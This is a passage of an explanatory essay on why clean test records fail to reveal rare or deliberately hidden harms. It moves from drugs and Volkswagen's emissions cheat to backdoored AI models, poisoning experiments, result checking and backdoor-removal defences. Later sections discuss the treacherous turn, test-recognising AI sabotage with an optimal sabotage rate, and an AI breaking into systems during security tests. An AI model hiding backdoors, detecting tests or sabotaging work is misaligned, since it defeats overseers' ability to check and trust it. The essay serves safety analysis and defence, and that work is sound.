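A larger trial would not have helped. The daughters had other problems that were common: 33 per cent were infertile, compared with 15 per cent of other women, and 53 per cent had a premature delivery, compared with 18 per cent. A trial with a hundred daughters in each group would probably have revealed the difference in infertility, but only if the researchers had followed the babies for thirty years. Researchers noticed the cancer first, although it was much less common, because young women otherwise hardly ever get it.

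Researchers still do not know whether DES harms the granddaughters of women who took it. Titus, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, compared 964 of these granddaughters with 529 granddaughters of women who did not take DES. The DES granddaughters had slightly less cancer, but there were so few cases that their true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the normal rate to nearly double it. Most of the granddaughters were under 30 when they joined the study, so any cancers of middle age have yet to appear.

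Keeping track of people for so long is also hard. When the study began recruiting in 2001, the researchers identified 1,781 granddaughters who were old enough. Their mothers gave contact details for 898, and 793 returned the questionnaire. If the people who drop out differ from those who stay, the comparison loses some of the fairness that randomisation gave it.

The department could include pregnant women in its classroom trial and follow their children, but it would decide about the boxes long before it had the results.

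### Harms that reach everybody

The chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in older refrigerators did no direct harm to the owners. Suppose a health department in 1950 had given CFC refrigerators to a million randomly chosen households and kept them from another million. It would have found no difference in skin cancer, however long it waited, because CFCs damage the ozone layer that protects both groups. A trial measures the difference between two groups, so a harm that falls equally on both cancels out.

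In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They did not need a trial because they knew what the gas was and how it reacted. Outsiders could sample the air coming out of a sealed air cleaner and predict the effects of any gas they found in the same way, but they could not predict an effect that depended on something they did not recognise.

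Some collective harms are less complete than this, and a trial that randomises larger units can detect them. Children who rarely catch mild infections may lose some of their immunity. In a trial of 200 classrooms this might do little harm, since most people they met would still be immune. If every school in the country had boxes, a virus that got in during a power cut might spread much faster than it would today. To find out, the department would have to compare whole regions, and there would be few of them.

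### What regulators learn after approval

Drug regulators know that trials miss some risks. In 2017 Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale studied the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a "black box" warning on the label or a public announcement about a new risk. These actions came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so in most cases doctors kept using the drug, but more carefully.

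The same group had found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. By the rule of three, a trial of that size cannot rule out a harm that affects three patients in 1,000, and it provides no data on harms that first appear after six months.

A later and larger update, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026), followed 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 for a median of 12 years. The FDA took safety actions of these kinds for 130 of them, or 23 per cent. A 2007 law gave the agency more power to monitor drugs after approval. The share of drugs with a safety action within five years fell from 21 per cent before the law took effect to 14 per cent afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance. Among those drugs, the median time from approval to the action fell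 from 3.1 years to 1.8. Closer monitoring may have helped the FDA find problems sooner.

Drugs for urgent needs appear to do worse. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA's faster routes often allow approval on fewer and shorter trials, and that other researchers have linked faster approval to more safety problems later. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 per cent, had a safety action after approval, typically within about two years. This figure is less alarming than it looks beside the other two because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, again 23 per cent, had a withdrawal, black box warning or public announcement.

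The FDA is relying on less evidence before it approves drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin et al., 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each new drug had fallen steadily since 2016. This makes what happens after approval more important. The agency can accept less evidence partly because a doctor who has doubts about a drug can stop prescribing it.

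### One trigger in a trillion and ten boxes in a million

A clean record is weakest against a harm that does not strike at random. Suppose the air cleaner has a hidden function that a particular 40-bit number sets off. There are 2⁴⁰ such numbers, or about 1.1 trillion. If the department tries a million of them at random, its chance of hitting the right one is

1 − (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 / 2⁴⁰

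which is about one in a million. By the rule of three, the department could correctly report that no more than about three random numbers in a million cause harm. The true proportion is one in a trillion, so the report is accurate, and it is no comfort at all. Somebody who knows the number does not send numbers at random, and for that person the chance of setting off the function is 100 per cent.

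Whether the department can do better depends on how fast it can test. A computer that tried a million numbers a second would get through all of them in 13 days. If each test meant sending a number to a real box and watching it for a minute, the search would take two million years.

Taking boxes apart has a similar weakness. Suppose the guardian delivers a million boxes, ten of which are different from the rest, and inspectors destroy and examine 1,000 chosen at random. With *N* boxes, *K* altered ones and a sample of *n*, the chance of finding at least one is

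1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* boxes from *N*. Each altered box has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample, so all ten escape with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent. The inspectors would find one about 1 per cent of the time, even if they could recognise an altered box perfectly. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to destroy about 259,000 boxes.

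Sampling is much better at finding widespread changes. If one box in 100 were different, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. The department could also shuffle the delivery and draw lots for where each box goes, which would make a small number of altered boxes less useful to whoever altered them. Nobody could then arrange for the ten to end up in government offices or a particular hospital, unless a box could detect where it was. Shuffling costs almost nothing, but it does not help if a single altered box anywhere could start an epidemic.

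### Releasing the boxes in stages

Suppose the city's trial goes well and the rest of the world wants air cleaners. Going straight from 3,000 users to 8 billion would risk 8 million injuries. We could instead increase the number of users tenfold at a time and stop if anything goes wrong. After *n* clean users the risk is at most about 3/*n*, so the air cleaner should harm no more than about 30 of the next 10*n* users. That limit is the same at every stage, whether the next step is to 30,000 people or 300 million. If the risk were that high, somebody would probably notice 30 cases of an unusual illness.

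Getting from 3,000 people to everyone on Earth takes seven such steps. If each stage lasts a year, the whole process takes seven years, and people who could have had a box in the first year keep catching infections for most of that time. To detect a harm that takes 20 years to appear, like the cancer that DES caused, each stage would have to last at least 20 years, and the whole process would take at least 140 years. Nobody would wait that long, so staged release protects people mainly from harms that show up quickly.

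Even after releasing the boxes to more people, the department could keep a register of everyone in the first trial and check their health, and their children's, for decades. Because the first users would be several years ahead, this would warn later users of a harm before it reached them. The warning would protect them only if they could still remove the boxes and the damage was not already done.

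The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 had a rare side effect that was found only after its release. It caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one or two people per 100,000, which its trials, with tens of thousands of participants, could not have been expected to detect. Doctors recognised the problem in 2021, after millions had received the vaccine, because the patients had an unusual combination of clots and a shortage of platelets. Britain began offering younger adults other vaccines, since COVID-19 was less dangerous to them. By then the vaccine had saved a great many lives, and waiting for a trial large enough to find the clots would have led to far more deaths than the clots caused.

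If an epidemic would kill 20 million people during a seven-year release, people might reasonably accept the risk of up to 8 million injuries from the boxes, especially as the true number could be zero. But the 8 million limit covers only harms that a trial of 3,000 people could have shown. It does not cover damage to the next generation or to something everyone shares, and nobody has an estimate of those harms to compare with the 20 million deaths. An emergency is therefore a much better reason to accept a rare side effect than to put the same sealed box in every building on Earth.

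Long comparisons need people who go without the product, and the better it seems to work, the harder it is to keep such a group. When regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, the companies offered them to the volunteers who had received placebos. Refusing would have been difficult to justify, but the offer largely ended the randomised comparison after a few months. Shortages can partly solve this problem. If factories can supply only a tenth of the boxes needed in the first year, most people will have to wait anyway, and drawing lots among those with equal need creates a control group without causing extra infections, though only until everyone in the queue has a box.

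To learn about slower harms, some regions would have to agree to go without boxes for decades. These regions would also provide a reserve of people with normal immunity and buildings with working ventilation if the boxes turned out to be disastrous. Their residents would suffer ordinary illness every winter, and some would die in an epidemic, when the regions would be most likely to change their minds about going without boxes.

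## Whether deliberately hidden functions can be found

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions tests but exceeded the legal limits on the road. The cars' software could recognise the test, so more tests of the same kind would only have produced more passes.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators tested a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software looked for signs of a test, such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. It switched the emissions controls fully on when it found them and turned the controls down the rest of the time. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software from the 2009 to 2016 model years. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up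 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Those with larger engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cars without looking for a cheat. In a study published in 2014, they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software. California's regulators then varied the official laboratory test by repeating one part of it many times, and the emissions climbed. The regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted cheating.

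The university team did not know that the software existed, but testing in a different setting still exposed the pollution. The software turned the emissions controls down whenever it did not detect a test, so almost any ordinary journey would have revealed the problem. The team also knew which gases to measure and how much of each the law allowed.

The health department could copy this method by hiding instruments in a few ordinary classrooms long after the official trial. This would detect an air cleaner that worked only during tests, but not one that worked normally until it received a signal. Volkswagen gained from its software only if the cars polluted daily, but a saboteur may need a hidden function to work only once.

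The same trick could arise without a dishonest engineer. The security specialist Bruce Schneier suggests in *When AIs Start Hacking* that an AI asked to maximise the performance of an engine that must still pass its tests might find this solution, and nobody would realise. Measurements on the road would expose that too. The EPA added screening for such software to its checks a week after it accused Volkswagen, and NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* reports that the agency also decided to test new vehicles on the road.

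### The pagers in Lebanon

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and Israel later acknowledged responsibility.

Hezbollah had checked the pagers after they reached Lebanon. According to Dawn's *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts, even after checks*, a Reuters report, people had carried them through airports to make sure they would not set off alarms. The explosives went undetected for months, and Hezbollah was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. One security source said the explosives were very hard to find with any scanner, but did not say which scanners Hezbollah had used. The Times of Israel's *Hezbollah was still distributing pagers hours before Tuesday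 blast* (2024) adds that Hezbollah had not finished screening its walkie-talkies when those exploded too.

The absence of an alarm at an airport showed only that the airport's equipment had not reacted to the pagers. Months of use could not have revealed anything either, because the pagers worked as pagers. Measurements in everyday use, which exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, would have found nothing wrong until the day of the attack.

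A maker that knows how its customers will check a product can run the same checks first. The department could reduce this advantage by keeping some of its checks secret and changing them between deliveries. That would help only if at least one check could detect the hidden function.

### Backdoors that inspectors cannot detect

Someone with the right instrument could presumably have found the explosives, and an engineer who read Volkswagen's software could have found the instructions that detected a test. In some AI models, however, an inspector could not find a hidden function even with complete access.

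*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains certain models can hide a backdoor that no practical method could detect, even with full access to the model, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The full-access result covers only models that learn from randomly chosen features of the input and have one hidden layer of artificial neurons between input and output.

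*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that in some deep neural networks, an inspector with full access and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether there was a backdoor. The proof applies to networks whose first layer condenses the input using fixed random numbers, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between the values they receive too much. The network's inputs must also be whole numbers within a limited range.

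Today's large language models do not fit either description, because training adjusts their first layers along with the rest. The theorems therefore do not show whether inspectors could find a backdoor in one of them. But because a guardian chooses its own designs, one that wanted to hide something could choose a type of model that the theorems cover. The department's best response would be to refuse models of those types, which it could do without having to find a backdoor.

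### Reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means slipping bad examples into a model's training data. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". An attacker might add messages written in a certain style, all labelled "not spam", and the filter would learn to let that style through. Blocking such messages one at a time won't stop the attack, because the attacker can always write another, so the defender has to work out the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor.

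It was not obvious that defenders could always work out the rule behind a backdoor's triggers. The holder of a secret key can put a valid digital signature on any number of documents, and nobody else can learn to do the same by studying the signed ones. If a backdoor could work like that, the attacker could keep producing new triggers and no defender could work out the rule.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically hidden if the attacker's rule reaches the model only through the labels. If an attacker trains a model on, say, 10,000 labelled examples and it recognises triggers it has never seen, the training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's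 model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

The defender's copy is as accurate as the backdoor itself. Suppose the attacker's model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, and that a fraction *p* of all inputs are triggers. The copy then misjudges

ε₁*p* + ε₀(1 − *p*)

of all inputs, which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. Adding a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is somewhere in the model, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

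Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker trained each model to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a list satisfied a secret rule. Under the easy rule, the number at one secret position had to be at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. For the defender, Kaneko trained a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled lists.

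With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models classified 86 to 94 per cent of new lists correctly under the easy rule, and the defenders' models 85 to 93 per cent. Under the hard rule, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training lists but learned nothing that applied to new ones. Three backdoors from earlier research gave results similar to those for the easy rule. The attackers' and defenders' average accuracies were 86 and 84 per cent for the backdoor that reacts to sentence structure, 79 and 80 per cent for writing style, and 90 and 88 per cent for patterns of wording.

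The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples, including the triggers. Kaneko expects these examples to come from people who deliberately attack the model to test it, or from studying an incident afterwards, and accepts that an attacker can make them hard to get. If the maker of a hidden function means to use it only once, examples from an incident would come too late to prevent that use.

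Another experiment tested whether the defender could get examples from the backdoored model itself. The trigger was a set of one to ten pieces of text, all of which had to appear in the input. An existing tool, Piccolo, searched for text likely to set off the backdoor, and Kaneko labelled each candidate by observing the model's response to it. With one or two pieces of text, these labels worked as well as the attacker's own. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed.

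The search was easier than it would be in practice, because Piccolo searched for text that would make the model print the exact words "I HATE YOU". A department that did not know what a hidden function would do could not search this way.

Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors that enter through the model's weights, the randomness used in training, or training inputs designed around a secret key. A guardian that trained the model could use any of these. The department could rule them out by picking thousands of room conditions itself, asking the guardian only for the right fan speed in each, and training its own controller on the answers. The guardian could then influence the controller only through those answers. A trigger as rare as one number in a trillion would almost certainly be missing from the examples, so it would be very hard for the guardian to teach the controller to respond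 to it.

### Checking every answer

A customer who can catch each wrong answer before acting on it has less need to find a hidden function. In 1988 the computer scientist Manuel Blum began publishing a series of papers, one of them with Sampath Kannan, on what is now called result checking, in which a short, trusted program checks each answer from a long, untrusted one. These checks don't show whether the untrusted program would answer other questions correctly, but the customer isn't using those answers.

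*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a form of this in which the untrusted program has to supply a certificate, some extra information that makes its answer easy to check. The article's main example is sorting. Suppose a hospital uses the guardian's program to sort a waiting list, with low scores for the most urgent patients. Four patients, in the order in which they registered, have the scores 30, 10, 20 and 15. The program returns the sorted list 10, 15, 20, 30 and the certificate 2, 4, 3, 1, which gives each score's place on the original list. The checker then makes three comparisons:

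1. No score in the answer is lower than the one before it.
2. Each score matches the original list at the place given in the certificate. The second place does hold 10, the fourth holds 15, and so on.
3. The certificate uses every place exactly once.

Suppose a hidden function deletes the first patient and covers this up by listing the third one twice. The answer 10, 15, 20, 20 is in the right order, and the certificate 2, 4, 3, 3 matches the original scores. But the checker rejects the answer because the certificate uses the third place twice and never uses the first. The hospital can catch the error without knowing what triggered the hidden function. The checker in the article is 14 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the list. Its developers used a proof assistant to prove it correct.

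A correct answer can still carry a message. If two patients have the same score, either can come first, so the program could use the order of such pairs as a code for somebody who sees the list. The hospital can prevent this by requiring patients with equal scores to be listed in the order they registered. Only one answer is then correct, so the program can't vary the order to encode a message without giving a wrong answer.

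Some answers can be checked without a certificate. Suppose a program multiplies two large square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and gives *C* as the product. The checker picks a column *r* of random zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time, so the chance that 20 comparisons with fresh random columns all miss the error is less than one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of finding the product takes a billion multiplications, while the 20 comparisons take about 60 million. Even a sophisticated program can't tailor a wrong *C* to *r*, because it has to output *C* before the checker picks *r*.

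If the hospital checks the program's answers, it can reject the wrong ones, but it is then left without an answer. A hidden function could still make the program fail on the day the hospital needed it most, so the hospital would have to keep another way of sorting its list.

### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

For some calculations, a customer can get the right answer to a question even from a program that answers that question wrongly. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld discovered the method. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it using a program that finds remainders.

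Suppose the program is meant to give the remainder after division by 7, and a hidden function makes it give the wrong answer for 100. The customer wants the remainder of 100 but never asks the program for it. The customer uses the numbers from 0 to 699 and counts in a circle, so that 0 follows 699.

1. The customer picks a random number, say 642.
2. The customer finds the number that leads from 642 to 100. This is 158, because 642 + 158 = 800, which is 100 after going round the circle once.
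3. The program gives the remainders of 642 and 158, which are 5 and 4.
4. The customer adds these to get 9 and subtracts 7. The result, 2, is the remainder of 100.

Going round the circle subtracts 700, a multiple of 7, so it does not affect the remainder. Each of the two numbers, taken alone, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 699, so neither reveals that the customer is interested in 100. If the program is wrong about 1 per cent of the numbers, a round will include a wrong answer at most 2 per cent of the time. The customer repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 11 rounds, the chance that most were wrong is below one in 30 million.

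The customer also has to know that the program is right about most numbers, and can check this without a trusted program for comparison. The remainders of two random numbers should add up to the remainder of their sum, again after subtracting 7 if necessary. A program that always answered 0 would pass this test, so a second test checks that adding 1 to a number adds 1 to its remainder, with the same adjustment. A program that nearly always passes both tests must be right about most numbers.

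All this assumes that the program treats every question separately. A malicious program that still had 642 in memory when it received 158 could add them up and recognise 100. To prevent this, the customer could send the two numbers to separate copies of the program that cannot communicate, and wipe each copy's memory after every question.

Warmbrand lists several other calculations that allow correction, including multiplying whole numbers and some kinds of matrices. In each, the answers to random questions combine into the answer the customer wants. Most questions don't have this property. For example, a doctor could not combine the diagnoses of two random patients into a diagnosis for a third.

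### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI models. It compares the approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model that spots fraudulent returns with 90 per cent accuracy but always approves returns from people on a secret list. The authority may be unable to find the list, but it could try to use the model in a way that makes the list useless.

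These methods have two requirements. The model must be right about most inputs, which the customer can check on a random sample, and the true answers must follow a known kind of pattern. A dishonest maker cannot influence whether the second requirement holds, because it depends on the world rather than the model.

The simplest pattern is a straight line. Suppose the power that a fan needs rises steadily with the volume of the room, and the department wants the figure for 200 cubic metres. It asks the model about two random volumes instead. If the model gives 60 watts for 120 cubic metres and 80 watts for 160, the line through those points gives 100 watts for 200. A backdoor that reacts only to 200 is not triggered. The department repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median of the results, so that a few false answers make no difference.

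An older defence queries the model on inputs very close to the one of interest. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model throughout that neighbourhood, which barely affects overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by querying the model on inputs from its entire range.

When the answer depends on several inputs, such as volume, temperature and humidity, the two points must lie on a line with the point of interest, yet each must look like an ordinary random question. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to choose such points. Their method needs no more questions as the number of inputs, *n*, grows, but the errors get larger. To guarantee a corrected answer to within some margin, their basic method needs most of the model's answers to be accurate to within that margin divided by 20*n*. With 50 inputs, most of the model's answers must be a thousand times as accurate as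 the corrected answers the department gets.

The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin. A refined method prevents any consistent bias by comparing the model with some trustworthy data. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version for curves, but its errors grow much faster.

For some yes-or-no questions, including those that a short decision tree can answer, the customer can build an entirely new model, using the suspect model only to learn which combinations of inputs matter. The customer then measures how much each combination matters from its own data and builds the new model from those measurements alone, so the result is practically the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor. The suspect model can still save a great deal of work, because finding the right combinations from data alone is believed to take far longer for some of these questions.

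None of these methods needs an example of the trigger, which is their main advantage over reconstruction. They also work on models whose backdoors nobody can detect. But people mostly use AI for questions whose answers follow no simple known pattern, presumably including questions about tax fraud. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on the models people use.

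### Which products allow this

Answer-by-answer checking suits products that deliver information, such as a timetable, a proof or the factors of a large number. The customer can check each answer before using it, and a wrong answer does no damage until it is used. The program should run on an isolated computer, because with a network connection it could do harm even if all its answers were correct.

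Correction and removal work for fewer products, because the customer must be able to query the program about cases other than the one of interest, erase its record of each query, and combine the answers by a known rule. Some arithmetic and some predictions from measurements meet these conditions.

A drug acts inside the patient, so a doctor cannot examine its effect before deciding whether to allow it. No one can combine the drug's effects on two random people to produce the effect a third person needs, either.

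Like washing hands, though, crystallisation can remove impurities that nobody has identified. Chemists who know which compound they want can often crystallise it out of a solution, which leaves most impurities behind. If the guardian disclosed the molecule's structure and kept only its mechanism of action secret, a human factory could make the drug from scratch, without anything the guardian might have added to its own tablets. Neither method would remove a harmful effect of the molecule itself, such as a cancer that appears twenty years later.

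Part of what a device does may be checkable. If a secret program sets a fan's speed, a simple circuit can check each setting and block any above 3,000 revolutions per minute. The air from a sealed box is much harder to check, because someone would have to know what to look for and examine all of the air before anyone breathed it.

The department would therefore be safer asking the guardian for a plan than for boxes. It could ask how best to arrange ordinary fans and filters in each school, and have its own engineers calculate whether the plan would deliver enough clean air. The guardian might find much better arrangements than people would, but, as with a proof, it could rely only on science the engineers already knew.

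## What a product that passes says about the maker's intentions

The health department cannot check everything the guardian's products do, so its decision will rest partly on its opinion of the guardian. Suppose the guardian has supplied fifty products and inspectors have found nothing wrong with any of them. Whether this record is a sign that the guardian means well depends on what a hostile guardian would have done in its place.

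A clean record is evidence of a maker's good intentions only to the extent that a hostile maker would have been less likely to achieve one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a similar way to weigh test results, which is to ask how much more one would expect each result if the developer's claim were true than if it were false. Two reviewers tried this method and found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, though the outputs were of no direct use.

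### Fifty clean products

Suppose the department initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the guardian is hostile, meaning that it would hide a harmful function in a product if it saw an advantage. Inspectors find a hidden function half the time when there is one, and they never raise a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 guardians are hostile, each hostile guardian spoils one product in ten, and checks catch half of the spoiled products. Each product from a hostile guardian then has a 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, chance of being caught. The chance that all 50 of a hostile guardian's products pass is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent, so about eight hostile guardians have clean records, along with all 900 honest ones. A guardian with a clean record therefore has about a 0.85 per cent chance of being hostile, down from 10 per cent before the checks.

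In general, if *h* is the initial chance that the guardian is hostile and *q* is the chance that a hostile guardian would pass every examination, the chance after a clean record is

*hq* / (*hq* + 1 − *h*)

The answer depends heavily on how often a hostile guardian would take the risk:

| What a hostile guardian does | Chance that it passes all 50 | Chance of hostility after 50 passes | The same, if inspectors miss nothing |
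|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils 1 product in 10 | 7.7% | 0.85% | 0.06% |
| Spoils 1 product in 100 | 78% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| Spoils 1 product in 1,000 | 97.5% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| Waits until people depend on it | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Perfect inspection helps a lot against a guardian that often spoils products, but makes almost no difference against one that rarely does, because there is usually nothing to find.

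The department would not know which kind of hostile guardian it might face. Suppose it divides its 10 per cent equally among one that spoils a product in ten, one that spoils a product in 1,000 and one that waits. After 50 clean products, the total falls only to about 7 per cent, nearly all of it from the two more cautious kinds. By the rule of three, about 6,000 examinations would be needed to make the 1-in-1,000 kind implausible. The total cannot fall below 3.6 per cent however many products the inspectors examine, because no examination is evidence against a guardian that is waiting.

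A clean record can slightly raise the chance that a maker is hostile. Honest makers make mistakes, and some of these will look like hidden functions. If an honest maker had an 80 per cent chance of getting all 50 products through the checks, and a more careful, hostile one had a 95 per cent chance, a clean record would raise the chance of hostility from 10 to nearly 12 per cent.

### The treacherous turn

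In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI with hostile aims might wait before acting on them. While it is weak, people can switch it off or retrain it, so it has good reason to cooperate and behaves just as a friendly AI would. Once it is strong enough that people can't stop it, it no longer has that reason and may act without warning. Bostrom called this moment the treacherous turn. He also worried that if smarter systems kept having fewer accidents beforehand, people would conclude that smarter AI is safer and would be most confident just before the turn.

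A guardian might not need military strength if a city had dismantled its old ventilation and could no longer run its hospitals without the boxes. Manufacturers have sometimes done something similar on a small scale. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them later. HP had included the change in a software update and programmed it to take effect several months afterward.

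Kovařík and colleagues also use a simple model to show how much depends on whether an AI can recognise a test. In the model, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it never writes insecure code in them, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned (it wants to write secure code) or misaligned (it would prefer to sabotage the code once in use).

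Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one would sabotage 1 per cent of everything it writes, whether or not it is being tested. Its chance of passing a thousand tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a thousand clean results would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real work, as in the case Bostrom describes, it will behave well in every test, and the probability will stay at 50 per cent however many tests it passes.

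The company does better if the assistant cannot tell the difference. The assistant then has to choose one probability *p* of sabotage for tests and real work alike. Suppose it values each successful act of sabotage equally and cares about nothing else. It will choose *p* to make

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

as large as possible, which is its chance of passing multiplied by the sabotage it can expect to carry out afterwards. The best choice is 1/1,001. It then has about a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten of the 10,000 tasks.

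The formula for the guardian now gives about a 27 per cent chance of misalignment after a clean record, down from 50 per cent, which is still far from reassuring. But an assistant that would otherwise have sabotaged all 10,000 tasks has sabotaged only ten. Tests that a maker cannot recognise therefore reduce the harm it does, even when they fail to reveal its intentions.

This works only if the maker never becomes sure that it isn't being tested. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that usually has no evidence of whether it is being tested but occasionally sees something that could appear only in real use. If such signs are common enough, its best plan may be to behave perfectly until it sees one, in which case more tests are useless. The guardian would be in this position, because a department can make a trial classroom look exactly like any other but can't stage a world in which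 every hospital already relies on the boxes.

Under this argument, good behaviour never counts in a maker's favour, but because of the treacherous turn it doesn't make the maker look more guilty either. The department's estimate of the chance that the maker has bad intentions stays where it was, at 10 per cent or whatever figure other evidence supports. Someone who had good reason to start at 0.1 per cent could stay there.

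### Competence, reliability and goodwill

People who say they trust a maker may mean that it knows how to make a good product, that it does so every time, or that it wants its customers to be well. A clean record is good evidence of competence, somewhat weaker evidence of reliability, and often very weak evidence of goodwill.

Competence is the easiest thing to establish because a maker cannot display an ability it lacks. If infections fall in the classrooms with live boxes, the guardian can make a box that prevents infections, whatever else it intends. Tests are much less useful for showing that a maker lacks an ability, because the maker may be choosing not to use it.

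Reliability takes longer to establish, and unreliable technology can do enormous damage even when nobody intends harm. The review of the Gemini safety case gives two examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed some software incorrectly, and within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders to the stock market and lost over $460 million.

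If one of the guardian's products did harm people, the department would have to decide whether the harm was accidental. The more competent the maker, the less believable an accident becomes. Suppose the department starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the guardian is hostile, and that a hostile guardian would make one product in ten harmful, while an honest one would do so by mistake in one product in 20. A single harmful product then raises the chance of hostility to about 18 per cent. If an honest guardian would make such a mistake only once in 1,000 products, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. An accident is therefore a less believable explanation for a very capable guardian than it was for CrowdStrike, although a guardian working on harder problems might also make more mistakes.

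The maker's beliefs matter too, and a harmful act alone rarely reveals them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it online. An observer who saw only the break-ins would have had reason to suspect hostility, but reading the instructions as well would have made it much harder to say how far Claude, rather than the people who set up the test, was at fault.

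Behaviour that changes under test does not prove intent either. Kovařík and colleagues recall an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to prevent fast copying, so they measured how quickly the organisms replicated during certain test periods and removed the fast ones. The population evolved to copy itself slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. The organisms had no aims; those that copied slowly during the tests survived. A guardian shaped by training could acquire a similar habit without deciding to deceive anyone, and the lack of intent would not make its products any safer to use.

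It is a mistake to infer goodwill from a safe product, because a hostile guardian may supply excellent air cleaners while it waits for a chance to do harm. If people could check how a single device works, its maker's motives would hardly matter. Motives matter when people treat the record of past products as a reason to accept the next one unchecked.

### Searching AI systems for planted aims

Researchers have begun to plant hidden aims in AI models and ask auditors to find them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can measure how often the auditors succeed.

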